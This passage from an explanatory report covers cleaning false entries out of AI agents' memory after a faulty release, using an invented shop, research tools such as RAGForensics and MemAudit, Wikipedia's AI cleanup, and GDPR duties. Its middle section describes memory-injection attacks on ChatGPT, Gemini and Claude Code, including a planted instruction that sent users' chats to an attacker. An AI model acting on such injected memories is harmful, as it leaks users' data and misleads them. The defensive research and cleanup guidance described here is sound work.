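Ganguly then used a real model with 230 million parameters and asked it 27 questions after corrections. The model gave the corrected answer every time with invalidation and never without it. The questions only checked whether the system passed on the right version of a short identifier, so they are good evidence that the mechanism works in a simple case. The prototype still depends on a complete record of what was derived from each memory.

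A sentence removed from a prompt can also keep its influence through the cache, because the cached numbers for later text depend on what came before it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes work by Zhu, Jung and Szyller in which a model could make different decisions from the same visible text, depending on whether it reused cached numbers or recalculated them. If B's rule came before a customer's message, the shop shouldn't keep the cached numbers for that message.

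Caches are the easiest form to purge because software can recreate them. The shop can clear them all and accept slower replies for a while. It should also end any open sessions, since their prompts may still contain the old refund rule.

### Learned skills and fine-tuned weights

A learned skill can spread an error by becoming part of later skills. The same survey describes an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent learned new skills over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

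If B saved a procedure that adds 60 days to the delivery date, the shop needs to check any procedure that A developed from it. Zep has a system that links parts of a skill to the past runs that support them. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system withdraws the dependent skills from search until they are repaired. The shop could then relearn the procedure from sound runs and test it on an order from 45 days ago.

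Fine-tuning is harder to reverse because it changes a model's weights by training it further on selected examples, and deleting those examples afterwards doesn't change the weights back. If the shop had trained A on B's conversations, the most dependable remedy would be to return to weights saved before that training and retrain without the faulty examples. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular examples without starting over, but LinEra and the other memory tools described here don't do this.

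Some systems fall between a text store and a fine-tuned model. In MemT-1.0, for example, the learned weights stay fixed while each new memory changes a separate grid of numbers. Correcting one fact requires evidence of which updates led the model to recall it, because the grid contains no sentence such as "Customers have 60 days" to find and edit. Restoring a copy of the grid saved before the trial would be easier.

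### Testing whether deleted facts resurface

An agent may still be able to use deleted information even when a search no longer finds the deleted record. *AfterDeleteBench* gave an agent a secret code, saved it in a summary, deleted the original record and asked for the code. The agent revealed it after one direct question in 68% of cases in one set and 64% in another. It never produced the code in 400 matched cases where it hadn't received it.

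That result isn't surprising, because the summary contained the exact code. A more demanding test left out the complete code but kept its three parts in separate records, along with a rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62–99% of cases. With one part removed, no model produced the full code, but each of the other two parts still appeared in 66–100% of cases.

The shop could have the same problem if B saved "The refund period is twice the exchange period" and another entry correctly listed the exchange period as 30 days. Deleting every entry that contains "60 days" would leave both entries, and A could still calculate 60 days from them.

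The scoring method can also hide a failure. In one comparison, two models scored zero for recovery because they answered in a format the scoring program didn't read. But their replies contained the deleted code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. Employees who test a cleanup should therefore read some of the agent's full replies.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested indirect questions more directly. They wrote 135 requests for agents to forget facts, categories of information, events from a particular period or conclusions that follow from other facts. Afterwards, they asked for the information in five ways:

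- asking about it indirectly;
- asking the agent to play a role;
- adding wording meant to bypass its safeguards;
- asking it to confirm or deny a guess;
- asking a question that required several steps of reasoning.

They also checked whether the agent had ever stored the information, whether it still remembered unrelated facts, and whether it could learn a similar fact later. Without these checks, an agent that never saved anything, or erased its whole memory, would appear to forget perfectly.

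None of the six memory systems passed more than about two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. Some still revealed the information in response to simple questions, while others deleted far more than the user had asked. The test is strict, and it depends on the agent understanding a request in ordinary language. An operator who deletes known entries with a database command doesn't rely on that understanding, so the failure rate doesn't apply directly to the shop.

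The types of question are still useful. After the cleanup, the shop could ask A whether a customer can return a coat on day 45, whether it is true that she has two months to return it, and what the last return date is for a sample order. It should also ask about customers' addresses and other unrelated facts, to check that the purge hasn't removed them.

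## How are wrong entries found when the record of origin is incomplete?

If the invented shop never recorded which version of its agent wrote each entry, or which of B's entries version A had read, it has no labels or dependency links to follow. But its database and server logs will have some information about the ten-day trial, and the entries themselves contain further clues.

### Clues to who wrote an entry

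The table ranks the clues roughly from most to least reliable as evidence of origin. A service account is the login that a program uses to reach the database.

| Clue | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Write time and service account | Entries that B's account saved, or that appeared during the trial | A's copies of B's error |
| Server logs | Which version handled the session behind an entry | Sessions whose logs have expired |
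| Copied phrases | Entries by A that repeat B's wording | Paraphrases, such as "two months" |
| Contradictions with a trusted source | Wrong entries by any author | Claims that no trusted source covers |
| Signs of machine-written text | An agent's text among employees' notes | Any difference between A and B |

If A and B had separate service accounts, one query returns B's 5,000 entries. If they shared an account, the write times only narrow the search to the 25,000 entries from the trial. The recorded times may also differ from when the entries were first written. A consolidation job may have rewritten one of B's entries a week later under its own account, and moving the store to a new database can reset every date.

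Server logs can fill some of these gaps. Matching an entry by session number is fairly safe, but matching by time alone is not, because both versions were answering customers in the same minutes. Logs of memory searches are the most useful, since they show which of A's sessions retrieved B's entries. The shop should check that the agent could not have altered these logs. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of logs designed to reveal tampering.

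Copied phrases are most useful for tracing an entry's source when the wording is unusual. If B called the refund period a "60-day comfort window", any entry by A with those words probably came from B.

A contradiction with the shop's policy page reveals little about who wrote an entry, but it is the only clue in the table that bears directly on whether the entry is wrong. Entries must still be checked carefully against the policy. An error in "Refund approved for order 733", for example, shows only when someone looks up the delivery date, and an entry that gives one customer 60 days may record an exception that a manager agreed to.

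### Working back from a wrong answer

A complaint gives the shop another place to start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics for document collections that a language model searches before it answers. It works as follows:

1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer to it.
2. RAGForensics searches the collection with that question and takes the five closest texts.
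3. A language model judges whether each text would lead to the reported answer, regardless of whether the text is true.
4. RAGForensics removes the texts that would, then searches again.
5. It stops once five texts have passed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three collections and three ways of planting false texts, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. The system classified 97.4–99.6% of the texts correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the sound ones.

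A simpler method was to have the answering model explain which texts it had used. This classified 83.4–100% of texts correctly and slightly outperformed RAGForensics in two of the nine combinations, so it is a reasonable first step. Flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability did much worse. It missed every planted text in one collection and wrongly flagged as many as 86% of the sound texts in another.

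B's error suits this method because it leads to the same wrong answer each time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGForensics can't trace attacks that produce random wrong answers, so a release that garbled many unrelated details would be harder to clean up. The judge also doesn't check whether an entry is true, so it would flag the manager's genuine exception along with B's rule.

RAGForensics checks only the entries retrieved for a reported question, so it might not find the entry about customer 204's lamp until she asks about it. But it could still save a lot of reading. If all 400 wrong entries ranked above the correct ones for some question, it would need 81 searches and 405 judgments to get through them, compared with 25,000 judgments for the whole trial.

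The method also helps show when memory isn't the cause. If the wrong answer persists after RAGForensics has removed the suspect texts, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error did not come from an attack on the collection. The shop would then check A's prompt and model.

### Replaying the answer without one entry

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, work backwards through an agent's memory by removing entries and running the request again. Each retrieved entry *m* gets an influence score:

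influence(*m*) = harm of the original answer − harm of the answer without *m*

Harm is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If A approves a refund on day 45 but refuses it once MemAudit has removed B's rule, the rule scores 1 − 0 = 1. An entry that makes no difference scores 0.

A second score measures contradiction. A small language model compares entries on similar subjects, and an entry that conflicts with the others scores high. MemAudit puts the two scores on a common scale, weights influence at 0.6 and contradiction at 0.4, and removes the entries with the highest totals.

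The tests used two agents whose memories an attacker had filled with false records through ordinary conversation. One agent answered multiple-choice questions and gave the wrong letter whenever a question contained the word "food". The other bought a particular brand when someone asked for a toothbrush. Before the audit, the attacks succeeded in 50–83.3% of cases, depending on the agent and model. Afterwards they succeeded in none, except for one combination of agent and model, whose rate is 10% in the paper's main results but 0% in another of its tables. Deleting the same number of entries at random barely reduced the attacks' success.

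These results depend heavily on the weights. When the weight on influence was changed from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8, the attacks still succeeded in 19–40% of cases, and a shop wouldn't know the best weight in advance. Tan and colleagues also did not report how many sound entries the audit removed.

The method failed when false records became common. When 20% of the question-answering agent's store was false, the attack never succeeded after an audit. It succeeded in 40–70% of cases at 25% and in 90–100% at 50%. With the shopping agent, the method began to fail at a similar share, somewhere between 15% and 24%.

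Duplicates help explain this. Suppose A retrieves two entries that both give 60 days. If either one is removed, A still reads the other and approves the refund, so each scores 0 for influence even though together they caused the error. The entries also agree, which lowers their contradiction scores.

Only 1.6% of the shop's new entries are wrong, but more than a quarter of its refund entries could easily be wrong. The shop might get better results by removing all the entries that contain the same claim and then replaying the request, although Tan and colleagues did not test this.

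### Tether: dependencies stated in conversation

Both methods look for the entries behind an answer. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, by Wang and colleagues, instead addresses cases where a conversation mentions what a belief depends on but nobody records the link. Their system, Tether, has a language model record such links as the agent saves its memories. It therefore can't rebuild links for the shop's existing 25,000 entries, but its tests measure how accurately a model can identify such links.

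The test agents checked items such as software before publishing them. A library might pass because a component it uses passed, and that component might pass because its signing key was valid. After each session, the model reads the transcript and about ten related records, then saves each result with a list of the exact versions it depends on. If the key is later revoked, or anything in the chain gets a newer version, Tether follows the links and shows the library's result as unsettled, so the agent checks it again.

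In the main tests, where the dependency and the result appeared in the same session, the model recorded 99.8% of the links. The agent published 0.3% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on, compared with 62% when its memory had no links. A smaller set of tests varied when the user stated the dependency:

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Failing items published |
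|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the result | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The model added no false links in these smaller tests, so missing links caused almost all the damage. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

Many links were never recorded because the model had retrieved only part of the store. When the dependency came first, the model recorded all 274 links whose statements were in the retrieved records and none of the other 52. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, did worse even in the main tests. It often failed to record revocations, and the agent using it published 30% of the failing items.

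Pasted documents stated all of these dependencies outright. A support agent seldom writes "I approved this refund because of the 60-day rule", so a model that reads A's old transcripts would probably recover fewer links than the table shows. The shop could instead recheck every refund decision from the trial. In the main tests, a similar blanket rule, to distrust all earlier results after any failure, was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks.

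### Why most flags can be false

Whatever clues the shop uses, wrong entries are rare, and this makes even a good detector produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the 400 wrong entries and wrongly flags 5% of the other 24,600:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Other entries | 1,230 | 23,370 | 24,600 |
| Total | 1,590 | 23,410 | 25,000 |

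Only 360 of the 1,590 flags (22.6%) are correct. The detector wrongly flags just one in 20 sound entries, but sound entries outnumber wrong ones by more than 60 to 1.

The list is still useful. An employee could read the flagged entries in about 27 hours at a minute each, compared with 417 hours for all 25,000. Deleting every flagged entry unread would lose 1,230 sound entries and leave 40 wrong ones, while deleting everything B wrote would lose 4,660 sound entries and leave 60 wrong ones.

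Narrowing the search first would help more. Suppose 2,000 of the entries are about refunds, and these include all 400 wrong ones. With the same error rates, the detector would flag 360 wrong entries and 80 correct ones, so 81.8% of its flags would be right. In practice it would probably make more mistakes on these entries, because correct and wrong notes about refunds look much alike.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors of machine-written text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. They flagged over 5% of new English articles. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, fewer than one in five of those flags were wrong. The shop's share of wrong flags is much higher, mainly because its false-alarm rate is 5%.

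### Estimating what the search missed

The shop won't know that 40 wrong entries remain, because it doesn't know there were 400 to begin with. It can estimate how many remain by drawing entries at random from the 23,410 that the detector didn't flag and having an employee check each one against the policy page and the order records.

A small sample can miss every remaining wrong entry. If 40 are left, a sample of 500 would contain 0.85 of them on average, and there is a 43% chance that it would contain none. If the employee finds none, the shop can calculate how high the true error rate *q* might still be. The chance of drawing *n* sound entries in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, or 0.6% for 500 entries. The shop could then be 95% confident only that no more than about 140 wrong entries remain.

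A sample of 3,000 would contain about five wrong entries. If the employee finds exactly five, the estimate is 5 ÷ 3,000 × 23,410, or about 39 wrong entries, with a 95% range from about 13 to 91. With the 360 already found, the total would be about 399, which suggests that the detector caught about 90% of them.

The shop can find more wrong entries with the same effort by sampling refund entries more heavily. The narrowed search left 1,560 refund entries unflagged, including the 40 wrong ones, so a sample of 300 of these would contain about eight wrong entries. The shop should still sample some of the other 23,000 entries to check that the error is confined to notes about refunds.

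### Removing faulty and machine-written text from Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors have long had to reverse faulty automated edits. Bots need approval before they start, and they edit through their own accounts, so editors can list everything a faulty bot changed. This works even for very active bots, such as Lsjbot, which had created about a million short articles by 2013. Wikidata, the database of structured facts that Wikipedia draws on, has a tool called EditGroups for undoing a whole batch of edits.

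Wikipedia's rollback button reverses only the most recent run of edits that one account made to a page, so it can't reverse a bot's change once someone else has edited the page. An editor then has to undo the change separately and resolve any overlap by hand.

Text that people paste from chatbots is harder to find because it appears under ordinary accounts alongside their own writing. Some Wikipedia editors formed WikiProject AI Cleanup to look for it. In 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, founding member Ilyas Lebleu described how members reproduced the style with ChatGPT and collected its catchphrases, which helped them quickly find some of the worst articles. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* warns against relying solely on detection tools because of their high error rates.

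In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a rule for quickly deleting unreviewed machine-written articles. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that administrators can skip the usual seven-day discussion if, for example, an article still contains a chatbot's reply to its user. According to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, stylistic signs such as frequent dashes are not enough on their own to skip the discussion.

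Text found to be machine-written still has to be checked for errors. Wiki Education, which brings university students to Wikipedia, ran the detector Pangram on 3,078 articles from its courses. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before ChatGPT's release, and that about half the staff spent a month reviewing those articles. More than two-thirds failed the review, with plausible sentences citing real, relevant-looking sources that did not support them. An employee at the shop who finds an entry citing the policy page should therefore read the page to check that it supports the entry.

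Wiki Education now uses Pangram's flags only to decide what needs checking. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the student to quote the passage behind each claim. The text can return if the student succeeds. But Wiki Education acknowledges in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) that it has no good way to measure what Pangram misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged articles against their sources would at least show how many unsupported claims get through.

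English Wikipedia also lets people revert some edits without checking each one. Its guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* applies when an editor with a history of AI use is blocked or inactive, and the timing and pattern of the edits match others that were very likely machine-written. Edit dates help narrow the search, because edits from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 are very unlikely to qualify. If such an editor is the only significant contributor to an article, anyone can nominate it for deletion. If nobody objects within five days, an administrator checks that the case meets the requirements and deletes the article.

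This is close to deleting everything B wrote, and it will sometimes remove sound text. Wikipedia can tolerate that because it keeps each page's full history, and anyone may restore the text after checking its sources and taking responsibility for it. Many company knowledge bases keep no such history. Before removing entries in bulk, the shop should export a copy of its knowledge base, or it may be unable to recover the sound ones.

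## What did cleanup after memory attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini involve?

Memory injection occurs when outside text, such as a web page or document, makes an AI assistant save a false fact or instruction in its memory. The assistant then uses that entry in later conversations as if the user had asked for it. Security researchers have reported this problem in ChatGPT and Gemini since 2024. Vendors changed their products after some of the reports, but there is no public account of a vendor removing false entries already saved in users' memories.

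In most of these cases, researchers attacked their own accounts to demonstrate a weakness, so there were no known victims to help. But the vendor can't assume that nobody else exploited the weakness before the fix.

### ChatGPT in 2024

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* in February 2024. By May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found that outside text could be used to change saved memories. His post *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he did this through a connected document, an uploaded image and, less reliably, a web page. He could save dozens of false entries at once or delete every memory in the account. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability.

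Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more serious version that Rehberger reported in June. This time the saved entry was an instruction that made ChatGPT send the user's messages and its own replies to an attacker in every later conversation. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September by blocking the route used to send out the data, but websites and documents could still add entries to memory.

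An instruction saved before September could therefore stay in someone's account after the update, but it could not send anything. It was harmless only while the block worked, and the security company Tenable later found a way past the check that OpenAI uses to prevent such leaks. An old instruction would probably have needed different wording to exploit this, but deleting it would have removed the risk.

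### Gemini in 2025

Rehberger's report on Gemini followed in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, he explains that a document he uploaded caused Gemini to save false personal details, including his age. Gemini repeated the false age when he asked about it.

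Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low, but did not rule out a fix. Rehberger promised to update his post if Google fixed the problem, but had not done so by February 2026. Google may have fixed it without telling him.

Rehberger recommended that assistants ask users to confirm each new memory before saving it. This would also make cleanup easier, because a user who has just opened a document is more likely to recognise a false entry than someone reading a long list of memories months later.

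### Later findings in ChatGPT

Tenable reported another form of memory injection to OpenAI in December 2024. The saved instructions could expose a user's other memories, including personal information. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists six requests for an update between January and March 2025, with no recorded reply. The advisory still described the weakness as unpatched in October 2026, but its timeline ends in March 2025, so that status may be out of date.

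Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, included memory injection among its seven findings. Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of them, but several others remained in ChatGPT 5. Tenable doesn't specify whether memory injection was among those, and it demonstrated that attack on GPT-4o.

Radware, another security company, demonstrated an attack called ZombieAgent that used ChatGPT's memory and its connections to other services (Nelson, *ChatGPT’s memory feature supercharges prompt injection*). OpenAI patched the weakness in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI also removed any entries saved before the patch. The OECD's claim that data theft had already occurred needs better evidence, because the page's summary is machine-written and Nelson describes only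 a demonstration.

### Attempts seen in use

The best evidence of memory injection outside a laboratory comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, intended to plant promotional entries in the assistants' memory. The companies spanned more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The prompts were typically behind buttons for summarising a page and contained instructions to remember the company as a trusted source. A few contained instructions to save whole passages of marketing copy.

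All 31 were real businesses, not criminal groups. Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked the links or how many memories changed. The results varied by assistant and over time. Microsoft has added protections to its Copilot assistant and could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour. This suggests that some attack routes have closed, but it does not show what happened to entries saved while they were open.

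A user who finds a note calling a website a trusted source may not remember whether she asked for it. Deleting the note is usually safer, because she can restate a genuine preference in a few seconds.

### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a useful comparison because its memory consists of text files on the user's computer. Researchers at Cisco found that installing a software package from an untrusted project could alter those files, a weakness they called MemoryTrap. In their demonstration, the altered memory led Claude Code to recommend storing a secret key in shared source code, without any warning.

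Besides the memory files, the attack changed settings that supplied text to the agent before every prompt, and a startup setting that turned automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it. Deleting only the false memories would have left these changes in place. Code that the agent had already written on bad advice would need a separate repair.

Before version 2.1.50, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, where they had the same authority as the developer's instructions. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in that version, which made the files less influential, but Cisco does not describe the change as deleting or repairing anything. Anthropic also told Cisco that it trusts scripts running under the user's account to modify memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

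*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for the security guidance publisher OWASP by someone who had worked on the Cisco research, called this the right fix "for the path we found". The qualification matters because other tools may still treat their stored memories as trustworthy.

### Finding entries already in memory

In most of these cases, the user had to find the false entries.

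| Case | Who had to find the entries | Notice when the assistant saved one |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, reported by Rehberger | The user | "Memory updated", with a link to the change |
| Gemini | The user | An on-screen notice with a link to saved information |
| ChatGPT, reported by Tenable | Not stated | "Memory updated" |
| Promotional links | The user; security teams could search for the links | None described |
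| Claude Code | Not stated | None described |

In 2024, a ChatGPT user who missed the notice that a memory had been saved had to read through the whole list of memories later. She couldn't easily narrow the search to the day she opened a suspicious document, because Rehberger found that the date ChatGPT attached to each memory wasn't the date it was saved. He also observed that ChatGPT sometimes called its tools at random, so an unfamiliar memory didn't prove that anyone had attacked the account.

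Microsoft also gives security teams a way to search email, Teams messages and click records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This narrows the cleanup to people whose assistant may have saved a false entry, but somebody still has to open each of those assistants' memories and check it.

Microsoft's Defender tools can search back only 30 days. A company that began looking in March wouldn't find a link an employee clicked in January, although the memory entry might still be influencing her assistant's recommendations. The company could search further back using browser histories or network logs if it had kept them for longer.

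A company using Claude Code could run a script on its computers to search the memory files for a known false sentence, then check the affected settings. For ChatGPT or Copilot, it would usually have to ask employees to inspect their own accounts.

### What ChatGPT users can delete and restore

Deleting a saved memory in ChatGPT does not delete the chat it came from, and deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several controls, each with a different effect:

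| Action | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a saved memory | That entry | The original chat; possibly a log of the entry for up to 30 days |
| Delete a chat | The chat | Any separate memory saved from it |
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | Nothing, though ChatGPT should refer to the information less | The chat, file or email that contains it |
| Choose "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats |
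| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Information remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Disconnect an app | ChatGPT's future access to that app | Past conversations that used its content |

OpenAI tells users who want to remove remembered information fully to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. After a memory injection, the chat to delete is the one in which ChatGPT read the malicious text, and that chat may appear to be about something else.

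Deleting that chat has become more important since June 2026, when OpenAI began introducing a memory system that draws on past conversations in the background. According to Thurrott, the system updates memories automatically and writes a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. If a user deletes a false entry but keeps the conversation it came from, the system could infer the same thing again, just as an agent could relearn B's refund rule from old transcripts. None of the researchers tested whether this happens in ChatGPT, but OpenAI warns that turning memory off and on again can create new entries from the remaining chats.

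The summary can also omit details that ChatGPT has inferred about someone and still uses, so a false claim may affect an answer without appearing in the summary. Below a reply, users can find a list of sources, which may include a past chat, saved memory or file. They can edit or delete this material, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The list helps users trace the source of a strange answer, although it doesn't always include everything that shaped the reply.

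A temporary chat can help test a cleanup. Before starting one, users can choose "Unpersonalized", which leaves out their memories and custom instructions. If a regular chat keeps giving a strange recommendation and an unpersonalised one doesn't, something in the account is probably responsible. A single comparison proves little because replies vary.

Some ChatGPT plans include version history for saved memories, which could help if an attack deletes them. Fone.tips, a consumer guide, describes a menu on the ChatGPT website for restoring an earlier version. Copying recent memories first would be sensible, in case the restore drops them. OpenAI cannot restore deleted chats, so a user who wants evidence of what happened would need to save a copy of the suspicious conversation before deleting it.

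The available controls differ by plan, region and memory system. In *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, for example, a user complains that the separate switch for chat history disappeared for people who kept the older saved memories. That is one person's report, but it shows why instructions written for an earlier design may no longer match what people see.

### What Gemini users can delete

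Gemini also keeps saved information and conversations in separate places. Users can find, edit or delete saved information on the "Personal context" page, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Deleting a chat also deletes its activity record and any documents or apps created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Someone who wants to keep a document should copy it before deleting the chat.

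Clearing the saved information may not be enough, because Gemini can also personalise its answers from past chats. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that this would be on by default in the countries where it was introduced. Deleted chats stop influencing answers after a short delay, according to *How Gemini Remembers You (and When It Won't)*, a blog post by the software vendor MemoryPlugin. A vendor's blog post is weaker evidence than a statement from Google would be.

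Google has also added a memory summary to Gemini, with separate instructions for viewing and managing it. It is unclear whether deleting a saved entry also removes the same claim from the summary, or whether users can restore an earlier version of either. After an attack, users should check the saved information, the summary and the original chat separately.

### What administrators can do

Workspace owners can manage some of ChatGPT's memory settings and decide which roles may use certain features. OpenAI does not describe a way for them to search every employee's memory for one false entry and delete it. If 300 employees had opened the same malicious document, the administrator could restrict memory while each of them checked their own account, but couldn't remove the entry with one query, as the shop could in its own database.

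When someone merges a personal ChatGPT account into a Business workspace, OpenAI transfers the conversations and memories, including any false ones. Nobody can reverse the merge, so the employee should review her memories beforehand. Deactivating the workspace later doesn't delete them.

According to Google, people who use Gemini through a work or school account can't delete their own activity or change how long Google keeps it. An employee may therefore need an administrator's help to remove a conversation, even if she is the only person who can recognise what is wrong with it.

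Idan Habler, who worked on the Cisco research, argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that companies should manage memory as carefully as passwords and system settings. He recommends recording where each entry came from, giving entries expiry dates and preparing to quarantine bad ones quickly, but he gives no test results for these measures. Records of origin would still fill the main gap in the ChatGPT and Gemini cases, because a vendor could use them to list every entry its assistant saved after reading outside text.

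### The same gap after a faulty release

Like OpenAI's fix to the Mac app, withdrawing version B closes the route into the memory store but doesn't remove the bad entries already there. The invented shop is better able to remove them than a ChatGPT user, because it controls the whole database. It also has a reason to do this centrally, because customers can't see the entries and would learn of an error only when version A gave them a wrong answer.

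A later rollback can make old entries more harmful. If a Claude Code user reinstalled a version from before 2.1.50, any false memories still on the computer would be loaded into the system prompt again and have as much influence as before. The shop would run a similar risk if it fixed A by making it rely less on stored notes, left the wrong notes in place, and then restored an older release that relied on them more. Its incident log should therefore record the date it withdrew B and the date it finished removing the wrong notes as separate events.

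## What must be corrected when an agent has recorded something false about a person?

A false note about a customer can break data protection law as well as lead to wrong answers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The invented shop is the controller of its customer profiles, even if an AI agent writes them and another company hosts the memory store. The UK has very similar rules.

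Suppose customer 204 asked version B why the shop had charged her card twice. The shop had made a mistake and repaid her the same day, but B saved "disputes payments" in her profile. Version A now reads the note and asks her for extra proof whenever she requests a refund.

### The GDPR's duties, in the order they arise

The duty of accuracy applies as soon as B saves the note. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate for its purpose, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 5(2) requires the shop to be able to show that it complies, which is difficult if its memory store doesn't record who wrote an entry or why.

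Once the customer learns about the note, she can ask the shop to correct it. *Article 16 Right to rectification* entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed. The shop could replace the note with "Asked about a duplicate charge on 4 June; the shop had made an error and repaid her." The new note would be accurate, but the shop should keep it only if someone is likely to need it.

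Article 17 gives her a right to erasure on certain grounds, for example when the shop no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. Inaccuracy isn't a separate ground, but a false note that serves no purpose should meet at least one. The right has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, so the shop can delete the note and still keep the payment record that tax law requires.

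If the shop needs time to check her claim, Article 18 lets her require it to restrict the note while it does so. The shop may then store the note but not use it, unless she consents or an exception applies, such as a legal claim. Recital 67, part of the GDPR's introductory text, suggests moving restricted data to another system or making it unavailable to users. Quarantine does this, but soft revocation does so only if every search filters out marked entries. Telling A in its prompt to ignore the note would not be enough. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, distinguishes such an instruction from switching off stored memory.

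After correcting, erasing or restricting the note, the shop must tell everyone it disclosed the note to about the change, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort (Article 19). Those recipients could include a payment company, a debt collector or the host of the memory store. AEPD warns that outside services may keep personal data in their own logs or in their own agents' memories. The shop therefore needs a record of what its agent sent to each service, and it must name the recipients if the customer asks.

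Article 12 gives the shop one month to answer her request, so if she writes on 10 June, it must tell her what it has done by 10 July. It can take up to two more months if her request is complex or it has received many, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must tell her within that same month, giving its reasons and informing her of her right to complain to a regulator or go to court. These are maximum periods, so a one-line edit should be made sooner.

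A person can exercise these rights only if the shop can find what its agent stored about her. AEPD expects agent memory and activity logs to be designed to allow access, correction, erasure and restriction. It recommends searchable memory with separate areas for different purposes, cases or users. The shop also has to look for the false claim in summaries and other derived entries, since correcting the profile may not change them.

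### When the note is an opinion or prediction

"Disputes payments" could mean that the customer has contested a payment with her bank, which the shop can check against its payment records. It could also be a prediction that she will contest future payments, which is harder to prove false.

In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that opinions and assessments can be personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments related to him. But he could not use the right to rectification to change his wrong answers, because the script's purpose was to show what he knew at the time. He could have the record corrected if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts or the comments did not accurately record the examiner's assessment.

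*Deldits* (2025) applied the same test of purpose to a public register. According to the court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (CJEU, 2025), a refugee known as VP had given Hungary medical certificates stating that VP's gender identity was male, but the asylum register listed VP as female. TGEU, a trans rights organisation, reports that the court judged the accuracy of gender data by the reason for collecting it and required authorities to correct inaccurate data without undue delay. The authority could ask for reasonable evidence, but not for proof of surgery.

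Neither case involved an AI-written inference, so applying them to the shop takes some judgment. The prediction about customer 204 is still personal data. She may not be able to prove that she will never dispute a payment, but she can show that B based its prediction on the shop's billing error. If B had drawn the prediction from another customer's messages, the mistake would resemble the mixed-up exam scripts. *Deldits* also suggests that the shop shouldn't demand unreasonable proof before making a correction.

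The shop can reduce this uncertainty by storing predictions separately from facts, with the date, the writer and the evidence for each. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, similarly advises controllers to make clear when a record is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. Labelling a prediction wouldn't justify keeping it if its only evidence was false.

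Regulators have said little about how to correct an agent's inferences:

- **Spain:** AEPD wants stored context to be up to date and free of contradictions, particularly when an agent uses it to make inferences or decisions about people. It doesn't set a test for when an inference is inaccurate.
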